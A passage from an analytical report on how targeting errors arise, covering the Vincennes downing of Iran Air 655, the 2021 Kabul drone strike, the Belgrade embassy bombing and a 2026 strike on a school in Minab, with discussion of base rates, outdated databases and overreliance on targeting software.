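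The officer who advised Rogers on air defence passed these reports on as fact. He did not look at the numerical read-out on his console, which showed the aircraft climbing. He told the inquiry that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" whom he knew to be reliable. Rogers relied on this officer and kept his own display on the gunboats.

### Scenario fulfilment and its rivals

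Fogarty asked a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist why the testimony differed so much from the tapes. They suggested scenario fulfilment, in which people interpret new information so that it fits the event they already expect. Once the coordinator was sure he was watching an F-14 on an attack run, he expected it to dive. On this account, he unconsciously altered the reading to match that expectation and wasn't lying or careless. Fatigue and the stress effects covered in the previous section would have made this easier.

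The explanation fits, but nobody could test it because the medical team arrived after the hearings had closed. Fogarty wrote only that stress and unconscious distortion "may have played a major role". He also offered the simpler possibilities that the coordinator mixed up the columns for range and altitude, or called out ranges that listeners mistook for altitudes. Someone who heard "eleven, ten, nine" as thousands of feet instead of miles would think an approaching aircraft was diving.

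Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* gives a fourth account. The Vincennes first tracked the airliner as number 4474. When the frigate USS Sides reported the same aircraft as 4131, the system adopted that number, and 4474 was soon assigned to a US Navy jet far away. Rogers asked about 4474 and was told it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the Navy jet.

The tapes give this theory some support. At 06:52 an operator on the Vincennes selected the new 4474 for five seconds, when the jet was 110 miles away and flying at 448 knots. The ship's first report of the incident gave the supposed F-14 a speed of 445 knots, though the Airbus never exceeded about 385. Fogarty rejected a mix-up of tracks because no second aircraft had carried the number 4131, but someone could still have asked about the old number. The timing fits the theory less well. The system dropped 4474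 about 40 seconds after the operator looked at it, so the number had probably gone before the last and most insistent reports of a dive. Confusion over numbers may have started the belief in a descent, but we still need expectation to explain why the belief lasted.

The crew's memories also changed to fit the belief that they were under attack. Several men recalled seeing the aircraft at about 7,800 feet. The wreckage fell through that height 33 seconds after the first missile hit. Fogarty concluded that the air controllers' supervisor had remembered the falling debris as the attacking fighter.

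The false account then passed up the chain of command. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, at first wrongly told the public that the aircraft had been diving at 7,000 to 9,000 feet and was outside its air corridor, as the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* recounts.

### Evidence that could not separate an airliner from a fighter

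Rogers gave the inquiry 16 indicators that had influenced him, but many of them would have looked the same whether the aircraft was an F-14 or an airliner. For example, the ship detected no radar signals from the aircraft, which was consistent with an F-14 approaching with its radar off. It was also consistent with a climbing Airbus, whose angle made its weather radar hard to detect.

The aircraft's silence was also weak evidence. Many of the warnings went out on a military frequency that an airliner cannot receive. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Assails World Body's Ruling on Airbus Downing* reports that investigators from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, found that only one request for identification was specifically coded for the Airbus. They also found that the ship could not hear the pilots talking to air traffic control. Aviation Safety Network's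 *Unlawful Interference Airbus A300B2-203 EP-IBU, Sunday 3 July 1988* says it is uncertain whether the pilots could have recognised that the warnings they did receive were meant for them. In a March 1989 resolution, ICAO's governing council attributed the loss to "errors in identification of the aircraft". It later sent the resolution to the International Court of Justice with *Observations of the International Civil Aviation Organization* (1992).

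Crowe defended the decision to fire, arguing that the F-14 label changed little because an unidentified aircraft from a military airfield would still have counted as hostile. An attacker could indeed disguise itself by flying in an airway and sending a civilian code. But this reasoning makes a mistaken belief that an aircraft is hostile almost impossible to correct, because it treats civilian behaviour as possible deception and military behaviour as proof. The climb was the best remaining evidence that the aircraft was not attacking, since an aircraft about to bomb a ship has less reason to keep gaining height.

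Crowe thought the false reports of a dive were unlikely to have decided whether Rogers fired. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the last of them "may have been pivotal". Crist's view seems better, because Rogers had held his fire at 20 miles and so was still open to evidence.

### Was it algorithm aversion?

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn and colleagues cite the case as an example of algorithm aversion, the rejection of a machine's output even when it is more reliable than one's own judgment. They write that Aegis "correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner" and that the crew rejected this identification.

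The only identifications of the aircraft in Aegis were "unknown assumed enemy" and "F-14", and operators had entered both. Crowe's review notes that the makers never advertised the system as able to tell what type of aircraft it was tracking, and that people still had to decide this. Aegis displayed the aircraft's position, course, speed, height and transponder code, which were consistent with an airliner but not enough to identify it as one. The radar could not show operators the aircraft's size.

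The air-defence officer never looked at the altitude read-out, so the crew did not reject it in favour of their own judgment. The large screens that he and the captain shared could not show altitude in real time, and no display directly showed whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. To tell that an aircraft was climbing, the crew had to rely on memory in a way that the Navy's later display made unnecessary.

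Aversion to the system's data may still partly explain the decision to fire. Fogarty thought that if Rogers had relied only on the data in the system, he might not have fired. The officer's remark about reacting to people rather than data also shows that he trusted people more. But the crew made the first mistake by trusting an instrument too much, when they identified the aircraft as an F-14 from one code that was not repeated.

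David Carlson, captain of the Sides, about 18 miles away, also put too much trust in Aegis. He judged the aircraft to be no threat because, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes case study*, it did not behave like a combat aircraft. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command, he concluded that it was an airliner but did not say so because he assumed that the Aegis ship had a better picture than he did. The ship did have better radar, but its crew had mistaken the airliner for an enemy aircraft.

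Because the crew had failed to read or pass on correct data, Crowe asked for displays that showed whether an aircraft was climbing or descending and kept vital information in one place. If the crew had instead distrusted a correct machine, the Navy should have taught crews to trust it more.

### Kabul in 2021 and the Red Sea in 2024

The American team in charge of a drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021 had far longer to identify its target than the Vincennes crew, which had only minutes. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at the city's airport, and intelligence suggested that the next attack would involve a white Toyota Corolla. The team followed one for about eight hours and then destroyed it with a missile. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. The strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children.

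Lieutenant General Sami Said, the US Air Force's inspector general, found execution errors, communication breakdowns and confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence that supports existing beliefs. The team had interpreted ordinary errands and containers of water as preparations for a bombing. Said found no violation of the law of war, but recommended that strike teams include someone whose job is to challenge their conclusions.

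Watching Ahmadi for longer didn't protect him, because the team fitted each new stop into the same story. An extra hour helps only if someone uses it to look for evidence that the team is wrong. Better recognition software would not have helped much either, because the analysts had correctly recognised the car as a white Corolla.

On 22 December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg, another Aegis ship, fired on American aircraft over the Red Sea. One missile destroyed an F/A-18F and another narrowly missed a second jet. The F/A-18F had been refuelling other aircraft and was descending to land on the carrier Harry S. Truman when its crew saw the missile turn towards them, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*. The crew ejected and survived.

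The cruiser had been defending the carrier group against Houthi drones and missiles, and its crew mistook the returning jets for more of them. The Navy's investigators concluded that the decision to fire was wrong, given the information available to the ship as a whole. They blamed the captain's poor grasp of the situation, his team for not challenging him enough, and too little training with the rest of the carrier group. Radars and computers had improved for 36 years, but a crew expecting an attack had again failed to combine what different people on the ship knew.

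These are famous disasters, chosen because of how they ended. Larry Lewis, an analyst at the American research organisation CNA, studied a broader set of incidents in which American operations harmed civilians, especially in Afghanistan. He separates cases in which forces mistook civilians for fighters from cases in which they attacked a real target and did not notice the civilians near it. Misidentification was a leading cause of the harm, so even perfectly accurate weapons could not solve the problem. His records can be used to work out what share of the harm each cause accounts for but, like the inquiries discussed in the first section, they can't be used to calculate an error rate.

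### How an image classifier errs

Software trains an image classifier by adjusting many numerical weights until the classifier's outputs match the labels on a set of pictures as often as possible. The classifier then scores each new picture for every category it was trained on. It raises an alert if the score for, say, "missile launcher" exceeds a confidence threshold that its users have set.

A model can learn errors from its labels, as with the farm trucks in the first section, or from accidental patterns in the pictures. If most of the launchers in the training pictures stood on bare ground and most of the lorries on roads, the model may learn to respond to bare ground. It will then do well on test pictures from the same collection but flag a lorry parked in a field as a launcher.

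A simple classifier must also choose from a fixed list. If the list contains only tanks, lorries and launchers, it will mislabel a combine harvester, possibly with a high score. Designers can add a way to reject unfamiliar objects, but that can fail too. A score of 0.9 can be read as a 90% chance that the label is right only if someone has checked the scores on similar pictures and corrected the scale.

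Changing the threshold trades one kind of error for another. When commanders lower it, the software misses fewer real launchers but flags more harmless vehicles. Raising it does the reverse. A better model can reduce both kinds of error at once.

Conditions in the field may also differ from those in the model's training data. Snow may cover the ground, a new drone may film from a steeper angle, or the enemy may buy a different lorry. This is called distribution shift, and it is dangerous mainly because the software may give no sign of it. According to the 2024 figures in the first section, Maven's accuracy fell by about half in bad weather or poor visibility. A single accuracy percentage doesn't distinguish targets the software missed from harmless objects it flagged.

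The enemy also tries to cause errors. Nets and foliage hide vehicles from people and software, and an inflatable tank can fool both. Some deceptions work only on machines. Researchers have designed printed patterns that look like decoration to a person but make a classifier miss an object or misidentify it. An opponent who obtains a copy of the model, or a similar one, can test such patterns on it before using them.

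Finally, an image doesn't show everything a targeting officer needs to know. A classifier may correctly identify a man carrying a rifle, but in many countries farmers and guards carry rifles. Whether he is taking part in hostilities depends on what he has done and is about to do. Software can combine the image with phone records or past movements, but it then infers his intention from patterns, as the team in Kabul did.

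### When most contacts are harmless

A detector's reliability in use also depends on the base rate, which is how often the thing it looks for occurs. Suppose 1,000 aircraft or vehicles pass a unit and 10 of them are hostile. The unit's detector catches 90 per cent of the hostile ones and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest.

- True alerts: 0.90 × 10 = 9
- False alerts: 0.05 × 990 = 49.5, or about 50
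- Share of alerts that are true: 9 / (9 + 49.5) ≈ 15 per cent

About five in six alerts are false, although the detector seems good on both measures. Overall accuracy can mislead. The detector classifies about 95 per cent of contacts correctly, but a broken detector that never raised an alert would be right 99 per cent of the time.

A human lookout with the same two error rates would also produce 9 true alarms and 50 false ones. For half of the alerts to be true, the lookout or the machine would have to wrongly flag only about 0.9 per cent of harmless contacts, instead of 5 per cent, while still catching nine of the ten enemies. Alternatively, the detector could be used where enemies are more common. If 500 of the 1,000 contacts were hostile, it would give 450 true alerts and 25 false ones, so about 95 per cent of its alerts would be right. A developer who tests software on equal numbers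 of hostile and harmless pictures will see a similar result, but a much smaller share of alerts will be right over a city, where enemies are rarer.

The Persian Gulf in 1988 was much closer to the first example. More than 1,000 commercial flights crossed it each week, and the last confirmed Iranian air attack on a ship had taken place five months earlier. The crew of the Vincennes had good reason to think an attack was more likely than usual that morning, because they were in a battle and Iranian fighters had taken off during an earlier battle in April. But even if a very small risk grows a hundredfold, most contacts may still be harmless. A crew in danger will also fire at a lower probability that the contact is hostile, as the previous section showed.

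A second check helps a great deal if it is independent. Suppose another detector with the same error rates uses different evidence to examine the 58 or so contacts the first one flagged. It confirms about 8 of the 9 enemies and wrongly flags only 2 or 3 of the harmless contacts, so just over three-quarters of the remaining alerts are enemies. The gain shrinks if the second check uses the same image, or if the analyst making it already knows the first result.

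That is one way to understand what went wrong on the Vincennes. Many people in the room had heard "F-14", and the coordinator and three others believed the aircraft was descending. Rogers may have thought that several trained observers agreed. But the F-14 reports probably came from a single code, and Crowe could not establish that the four men had independently concluded that the aircraft was descending.

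### What software would change

Software can prevent some of the kinds of error made on the Vincennes. A computer can use successive altitude measurements to work out whether an aircraft is climbing, and a jammed gun doesn't affect the calculation. It can also check a late departure against an airline timetable, and detect that a military code came from the airfield rather than from the aircraft 30 miles away. The Navy's later experiments with displays support this. Little of it needs AI, however. An upward arrow on the display would have contradicted the reports of a dive, though the air-defence officer would still have had to look at it.

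The case for AI is stronger where there is too much for people to watch. In Kabul, software that searched the video for people near the car might have drawn attention to a child before the launch. Under Lewis's distinction, finding an unnoticed person beside a target is a recognition problem, which classifiers can be good at. Working out that Ahmadi was not a bomber was a different problem. The software would have received the same tip about a white Corolla and could have found that his car matched it.

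Software can also repeat errors that come from orders. A program that followed the Gulf rules of 1988 would have labeled every aircraft from Iran an assumed enemy, more consistently than any petty officer. Crist had that guidance corrected after the disaster. Crowe's point that an attacker can imitate an airliner also applies to software. If designers program it to treat civilian signals as possible deception, it will discount them as readily as the crew did, but if they program it to trust those signals, an enemy will send them to avoid being identified.

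The crew would find the label on the large screen at least as persuasive if a machine had assigned it. A crew that already expects an attack is unlikely to question a label that confirms it. In 1988 someone could in principle have asked the identification supervisor what he had seen and how often. A classifier can output a score, but it often can't provide a reason that an officer could check in 30 seconds. Software can also assign the wrong label itself, as it did in 2003 when American Patriot batteries misidentified allied aircraft.

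AI mainly adds the risk of the common-cause error described in the first section. Two human crews saw Flight 655 and came to different conclusions, though Carlson kept his to himself. If the Vincennes and the Sides had both relied on the same model to identify the aircraft, and the model had been wrong, both would have made the same mistake, and the Sides could not have served as a check.

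## Outdated records in the targeting chain

The crew of the Vincennes misjudged an aircraft they were tracking live. Planners who choose buildings as targets usually work from records that other people made, sometimes years before. A building's use can change without anyone updating its record. American weapons hit the points planners had chosen when they destroyed an embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and a school in Minab in 2026.

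### How a wrong entry survives review

Several people work on a target before the American military attacks it, which seems to give them four or five chances to catch a mistake. An analyst nominates the target, and specialists measure its coordinates. Staff compare it with the no-strike list, a register of hospitals, schools, embassies and other protected places. A lawyer then reviews it, and a commander approves it.

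In practice, there may be only one chance to catch an outdated record, or none. The specialist checks that the coordinates match the building in the file. The lawyer relies on the file to identify the building as a naval headquarters, and asks whether a naval headquarters is a lawful target. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the Minab strike, argues that a lawyer working from the old classification would not have found the error. Each reviewer can do the job properly and still rely on the previous step to have identified the building correctly. The commander then sees a file with several approvals and may think that several people have independently judged the building to be military.

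Suppose 20 records in a hypothetical list of 1,000 targets are out of date. A reviewer who looks at fresh imagery catches four out of five of them, so 4 get through. A second reviewer with separate evidence and the same success rate would leave about 1, and a third would probably leave none. But if the reviewers only compare each target sheet with the database, the sheet will match because somebody copied it from there. All 20 outdated records will pass, however many reviewers sign off.

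Agreement between databases can mislead. If two databases copied an address from a third, all three will agree, but their entries count as only one piece of evidence. To detect this, a reviewer has to ask where each entry came from and when someone last looked at the place itself.

Reviewers have an understandable reason not to recheck every record. In the example, 98 out of 100 records are correct, so reviewers would find nothing wrong in nearly every check, and the work would look wasteful until a bad record got through.

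### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade

On the night of 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American B-2 bomber dropped five satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three Chinese journalists and injuring about 20 people. The intended target was the headquarters of the Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement, a Yugoslav arms agency a few hundred metres away. The main public accounts of the error came from Thomas Pickering, an under secretary of state, who explained it to the Chinese government in June 1999, and George Tenet, the director of the CIA, who testified to a House committee in July.

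The CIA had proposed the target, the only one it nominated during the campaign. One of its officers had the directorate's street address, 2 Bulevar Umetnosti, but none of his three maps marked the building. He adapted a method that soldiers use to find positions in the field, estimating where number 2 should be from known addresses on parallel streets. This works only if the streets follow the same numbering, and it led him to the wrong building. Tenet told the committee that the method was unsuitable for choosing where to drop bombs.

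A correct database could still have exposed the mistake. The Chinese embassy had moved to its new site in 1996, but military and intelligence targeting and no-strike databases still listed it at its old address across the river. American diplomats had visited the new embassy, but nobody had passed its location to the people who kept the databases. So when staff compared the target's coordinates with the protected sites on file, they found no conflict. Analysts also saw nothing in satellite images that marked the building as an embassy.

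The later reviews were circular because staff at US European Command compared the target sheet with information from the original analysis. They confirmed that the numbers matched but learned nothing about who occupied the building.

One intelligence officer believed that the directorate was in a different building nearby, and in the days before the bombing he raised this with colleagues and with the American task force in Naples. He did not know that the building on the list was an embassy. He and other working-level staff discussed his concern only informally, and nobody took the target off the list.

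The government then promised to keep its databases more up to date, tightened the procedures for checking targets and required American officials to report when a foreign embassy moved or opened. In 2000 Tenet dismissed one CIA officer and reprimanded six others. The reporting rule addressed the Belgrade error, but it covered only embassies, and nobody abroad has the routine job of telling the Pentagon that a barracks has become a school.

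China did not accept that the bombing was a mistake. In October 1999 *The Observer* reported that it was deliberate, which American officials denied. Nearly all of the detailed evidence for the official account comes from the US government, which dropped the bombs, but the evidence is specific and embarrassed the agencies that gave it.

The old maps and databases explain why nobody recognised the embassy, but not why the CIA picked that building. Accounts of the bombing often blame an outdated map, as Just Security does in passing. An up-to-date no-strike list would have stopped the attack even after the CIA had picked the building, which is the reason for having an independent check.

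### How the Minab school stayed on the target list

Minab is a town in southern Iran near the Strait of Hormuz. The building that became the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school was once part of a Revolutionary Guard navy base. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence agency, classified it as military, which was correct at first.

According to Just Security, between 2013 and 2016 the Iranians fenced the building off from the base, removed watchtowers and opened three public entrances. They painted a sports field on the asphalt and decorated the walls in blue and pink. Tehran Times' *Tehran court opens hearing into Minab school bombing lawsuit against US* reports that lawyers for the victims' families said the school had operated since September 2015. It had a website or other online presence for years. The Guard still used the neighbouring buildings, and Associated Press'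 *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* places the school inside the same outer walls as the base. An analyst who glanced at the whole compound would therefore still have been right to call it military.

*Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, a Bloomberg News investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times, is the fullest account of what happened on the American side. It draws on officials directly involved in the Pentagon's inquiry. Many other outlets have repeated its findings, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

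In 2019 an American analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a system that had no connection to the main targeting database. Bloomberg reported that the analyst's note mentioned modifications to the site, while an unnamed US official told the Associated Press that the analyst had identified the building as a school. The difference matters because a planner who read that the building was a school would have had to remove the target, while a note about "new walls" would have left the planner to work out what they meant.

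The main database is the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), which DIA oversees. It dates from the 1980s, and people still enter much of its information by hand. At least two other intelligence databases have never been linked to it, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report. In the mid-2010s some of the target data for Syria was 10 or 20 years old. DIA is years behind schedule in replacing MIDB with a more automated system, the Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System (MARS). In 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, warned of long-standing deficiencies.

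Staff reviewed the Minab building several times without correcting its entry. The New York Times reported that they used seven-year-old imagery, which would date from about 2019. Commercial satellite images from 2018 already show painted walls, a football pitch and rows marked out for school assembly. If both reports are right, the imagery staff used probably showed signs of a school too, unless it was much less detailed. If it did, the age of the imagery was only part of the problem, because correcting the entry also required someone to check it against the images.

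### The last review before the strike

In late February 2026 the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming opening attack on Iran, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Staff at Central Command entered the Minab site, still classified as a Revolutionary Guard facility, into the Maven Smart System along with many others. The system recommended it as a target for the first day.

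In earlier conflicts, staff spent hours listing proposed targets and assessing how each one served the operation's objectives. People involved in the inquiry said that with Maven much of this work took several minutes. They didn't say how much of the time saved had gone into checking whether the information was current. The loss was small if staff had spent those hours copying coordinates between systems, but serious if analysts had also used them to open the imagery.

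The officials said some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag old information or contradictions in the intelligence. It isn't clear why they expected this. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts said the government was responsible for the quality of the data, but that users' understanding of such tools often comes to differ from the contract. A reviewer who expected Maven to flag these problems could approve a target because it had raised no warning, even though it may not have been checking for them.

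US doctrine includes an optional step called target vetting, in which staff check the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether anyone started vetting them. A former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign.

The Pentagon had also cut most of the staff whose job was to look for civilians. It had built up civilian-harm teams after the Kabul drone strike of 2021, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut their staff by roughly 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 people. Central Command's team fell from ten to one. Review by these teams wasn't mandatory but had become routine, yet no team member reviewed the Minab site. Officials attributed this to the cuts and to a decision to leave the teams out of planning and operations.

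The officials could not say whether such a review would have raised questions about the school. The review had a better chance of doing so than a check of the paperwork, because the team starts from the place itself, mapping the civilian surroundings and assessing who is likely to be there. But one person could not have done this for 1,000 targets in a few days, and ten might have managed only the riskiest ones, which may not have included a small building inside a known naval base.

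Wes Bryant, a former branch chief at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, told the Associated Press that the cuts also stopped the office's work on updating the no-strike lists. He added that people there already knew the lists were out of date. The cuts therefore ended an effort to fix a problem that existed before Hegseth arrived.

### What happened on 28 February, and how many died

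Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40 that Saturday morning, a school day in Iran. Teachers in Minab called parents and asked them to collect their children. Missiles hit the school sometime after 10.

The Los Angeles Times reports two missiles at the school, and Just Security reports three. According to Just Security, the principal moved pupils to a prayer room after the first impact, and the second missile hit that room. Survivors also told the court in Tehran about three blasts. The Associated Press could not establish the number, but satellite images it analyzed showed damage to at least five buildings in the compound, so one of the blasts may have been at a neighboring building. Investigators still need to determine how many missiles hit the school and, if there was time between the impacts, whether anyone could have called off a later one.

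Published death tolls range from about 150 to 175. Airwars, a London group that tracks civilian harm, made the most careful count. It identified 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or under, and puts the total between 157 and 168. The adults included 26 school staff and five parents who had lost at least one child in the attack. Airwars also estimates that 95 to 111 people were injured.

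A local prosecutor put the death toll at 156, according to Shalev's *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (2026). Iranian state media reported 168, a number that the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, cited as "reported" in OHCHR's *UN High Commissioner for Human Rights Volker Türk statement* (2026). Iran's government has used 168 as a slogan, but that doesn't make the number wrong. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), written less than a month after the strike, gives the highest figure, at least 175. The Airwars range deserves the most trust because it is based on a list of names, which is harder to inflate than a total.

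### What the United States has said officially

American officials have said very little on the record about the cause. Shalev writes that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, conceded on 19 May that the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. President Trump told reporters in the summer, "I don't think it was us." His doubt has little support, because the United States is the only country known to have fired Tomahawks in the war and weapons experts identified fragments from the site as parts of one.

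Nearly everything else comes from the anonymous accounts, including the analyst's note, the minutes spent on target lists and the faith in Maven. These sources had direct access to the inquiry, but they chose what to disclose, and some may have wanted to defend their colleagues or attack Hegseth's cuts. Their account of the old database entry is the best supported, because it fits the satellite images and officials told the New York Times and the Associated Press similar things. The claim about overreliance on Maven comes only from the Bloomberg investigation.

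The Pentagon's report remains unpublished, though officials said in September that it had been nearly complete for months. Some in the Pentagon planned to hold it until at least after the midterm elections, which have now passed. On 22 November, 72news.ru (2026), a Russian regional site relaying an article in The Atlantic, wrote that the Pentagon still had not made the causes public. There was no sign of the report by early December.

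Members of Congress have tried to force the report's release. The House defence policy bill would require the Pentagon to give it to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it, according to The Straits Times. But the Pentagon decides when the report is complete, and the committee's copy need not become public. By comparison, the Pentagon took less than a month to accept responsibility for the Kabul strike and explain it.

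### Who or what was to blame

Some former officials blame the strike on the people who gather intelligence and compile target lists before a war, not on AI, Albergotti reported in March in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026). They said the Minab compound had probably been on a list that Central Command keeps and updates over decades. They also said the military mostly uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets, while this one was fixed and familiar. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He said targeting had withered as a career field during two decades of counterterrorism.

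The officials who spoke to Bloomberg in September listed overreliance on AI as one of several causes, along with old intelligence, haste and staff cuts. Palantir replied that neither the data in the system nor the job of spotting flaws in the intelligence was its responsibility. It also said that no evidence pointed to its software as the cause.

These three accounts could all be true if staff relied on Maven for a check that Palantir had never promised to provide. The former officials explain where the false entry came from, and they are almost certainly right that people classified the building and failed to update the entry. Bloomberg's sources explain why nobody caught the mistake in February 2026. Palantir's statement is about its contractual duty.

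Knowing whether Maven could flag old data would help to divide the blame. The Asser Institute writes, without giving a source, that systems of this kind have functions to flag the age of data and prompt further checks, which planners would have to set up correctly. If Maven had such a function and Central Command left it off, the staff's expectation was reasonable and the fault lay in how the command set up the software. If Maven had no such function, somebody should have told the users. Palantir added new checks after the strike, which suggests that the earlier ones were absent or too weak.

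In a description that fits both possibilities, Just Security argues that the AI did not create the error but may have "laundered it into the strike package with a false aura of analytical confidence." This is the risk of data fusion mentioned in the first section, and it grows when the old entry appears among more than 150 data sources with a recommendation attached.

The UN fact-finding mission on Iran examined state responsibility, and in September it found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reports that the mission found the school clearly identifiable and without military use. The mission concluded that US forces knew there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and acted recklessly, which is worse than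 negligence. According to Shalev, the mission wrote to Washington three times and received no reply. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that a White House spokeswoman later said the UN Human Rights Council had "accomplished nothing for human rights".

Just Security took a more cautious view before the UN report. It considered that failing to verify the target breached the law of war, but that a war crimes prosecution under the Rome Statute, the treaty of the International Criminal Court, was unlikely to succeed because nobody in the targeting chain appeared to know that the building was a school. It saw a stronger case for dereliction of duty under US military law, which doesn't require intent. The Asser Institute disagrees, arguing that a gross failure to verify can itself be evidence of intent or recklessness.

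The disagreement is partly about law and partly about what people knew. The 2019 note shows that one analyst knew about the changes, but not that a commander did. Bryant's remark about the no-strike lists is better evidence for recklessness, because someone who knows that a list is out of date and attacks without another check has accepted a risk. But it doesn't show that the officers who approved this strike knew the lists were out of date. The UN finding also uses a lower standard of proof than a criminal court would, and Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* notes that the report isn't binding.

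The UN report says that the United States relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. This fits badly with the rest of the report, and none of the American accounts mention it. If this is true, planners may have had a recent tip as well as an old label, and the label would have made the tip seem plausible. It would be rash to draw firm conclusions from a claim with only one source.

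### Would AI have caught the error?

Albergotti defends the software and also argues that AI would probably not have made this mistake, since a closer look at the imagery or an internet search could have revealed the school. Iranian business listings included it.

The argument is strong as far as information is concerned. The wall, the entrances and the sports field were visible from space. Software can compare an old image with a new one and mark what has changed, without the lapses in attention that a person might have after checking hundreds of compounds. A language model could search for each site's address in Persian. Some targeting experts suggest automatically comparing target records with services such as Google Maps and having people review any mismatch.

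But Central Command already had AI, and the school was still on its target list. According to Albergotti's sources, the military could have sent the site for a detailed comparison by image-recognition software if a human reviewer had first noticed an anomaly. It is unclear whether anyone did. Under that arrangement, the software helps only with targets that somebody already doubts. If nobody doubted the target in Minab, the military may not have used its most useful tool.

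The claim holds only if the software checks every target automatically and has evidence from outside the target file. A program that searched only MIDB would have found the building classified as military and confirmed the target. A program with access to the analyst's note could have found the contradiction in seconds. The main obstacle was the missing connection between MIDB and the system that held the note.

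The check would also produce false alarms. In the earlier example of 1,000 targets with 20 outdated records, software that caught 80 per cent of the outdated records and wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the rest would flag 16 outdated records and 98 current ones.

- Outdated records flagged: 0.80 × 20 = 16
- Correct records flagged: 0.10 × 980 = 98
- Share of flags that are right: 16 / (16 + 98) ≈ 14 per cent

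A reviewer would have to examine 114 targets to find the 16 bad ones. At an hour each, a team of ten could do that in less than two days, while one person would need about three weeks. Four bad targets would still get through, which would be much better than letting all 20 pass. But this depends on having people to check the flagged targets, and a command that has shortened its review to minutes may dismiss the flags.

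Palantir's new checks are meant to work in a similar way. A person familiar with them told Bloomberg that they "re-review underlying intelligence" for inconsistencies, inaccuracies and factors that would disqualify a target. The person said the checks have already caught some anomalies. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because it comes from one unnamed person and doesn't include the number of anomalies, false alarms or missed errors. "Underlying intelligence" could also mean little more than the old files themselves.

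The Pentagon could test the claim fairly easily by running the new checks on the full target list for 28 February, using only information available that morning, to see whether they flag the school and how many other targets they flag. It could also add known schools and clinics, falsely labelled as military sites, to a practice list and count how many the software and its users find. Nobody has published such a test.

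A much simpler rule might have been enough. If Maven had shown the date on which someone last verified each building, and staff had refused to approve any fixed target without a recent check, they would have had to review the Minab entry again. This rule requires a date field and a commander willing to hold back targets, but no AI.

### What AI changed between Belgrade and Minab

| Step | Belgrade, 1999 | Minab, 2026 |
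|---|---|---|
| First error | A CIA officer put a real target at the wrong place | DIA kept an old classification after the building became a school |
| Protected sites | Databases had the embassy at its former address | Target developers did not know the building was a school |
| Correct information | US diplomats had visited the new embassy | Satellite images, websites and one analyst's note showed the change |
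| Doubts | An officer questioned the target within days of the attack | An analyst recorded the changes about seven years earlier |
| Review | Staff compared the target with data from the same source | Staff used the old entry, and some expected Maven to flag problems |
| Attack | Five guided bombs hit the chosen building | Two or three missiles hit the school |
| Explanation | Officials gave a public account within weeks | The Pentagon had published no findings after nine months |

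The Belgrade bombing shows that this kind of error can occur without AI. In both cases the weapons worked as intended, and the US government had the correct information, but not in the systems that planners consulted. The failure carried over through the organisation when Central Command gave its software the same kind of outdated record that had misled people 27 years before.

AI probably affected how people reviewed targets more than it affected the outdated record. Reviewers in 1999 were responsible for checking targets, though they did it badly, while some reviewers in 2026 seem to have believed that software was doing the checking. Faster preparation also left less time for a chance discovery like the one that made the CIA officer suspicious. More time would not have guaranteed a different result, since the officer had several days and still failed to stop the attack.

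It is harder to say how much of this to blame on Maven. Political leaders demanded the scale of the opening attack, and Hegseth cut the teams that looked for civilians. Without Maven, staff under the same orders might have struck fewer targets, or they might have approved the same outdated list with even less scrutiny. The Pentagon could narrow this down by releasing the log that shows who opened the Minab file before the strike, how long they had it open, and what Maven displayed to them.

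## Trusting machine advice too much or too little

Before the strike on Minab, some Central Command staff expected Maven to warn them about old or contradictory intelligence. Psychologists have studied this kind of reliance on machines since the 1990s, mostly in aviation and medicine. People can also ignore a machine's correct advice, which can be just as deadly.

### Omission, commission and aversion

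Automation bias takes two forms. In an error of omission, the user fails to act because the machine raised no alert, as may have happened at Minab. In an error of commission, the user acts on wrong advice, for example by approving a strike on a lorry that software has labelled a missile launcher. Errors of commission are easier to guard against because the user has a specific claim to check. Without an alert, the user doesn't know where to look. A software fault can cause a missing alert, as it did at Dhahran in 1991, when a Patriot air-defence battery failed to track an Iraqi missile.

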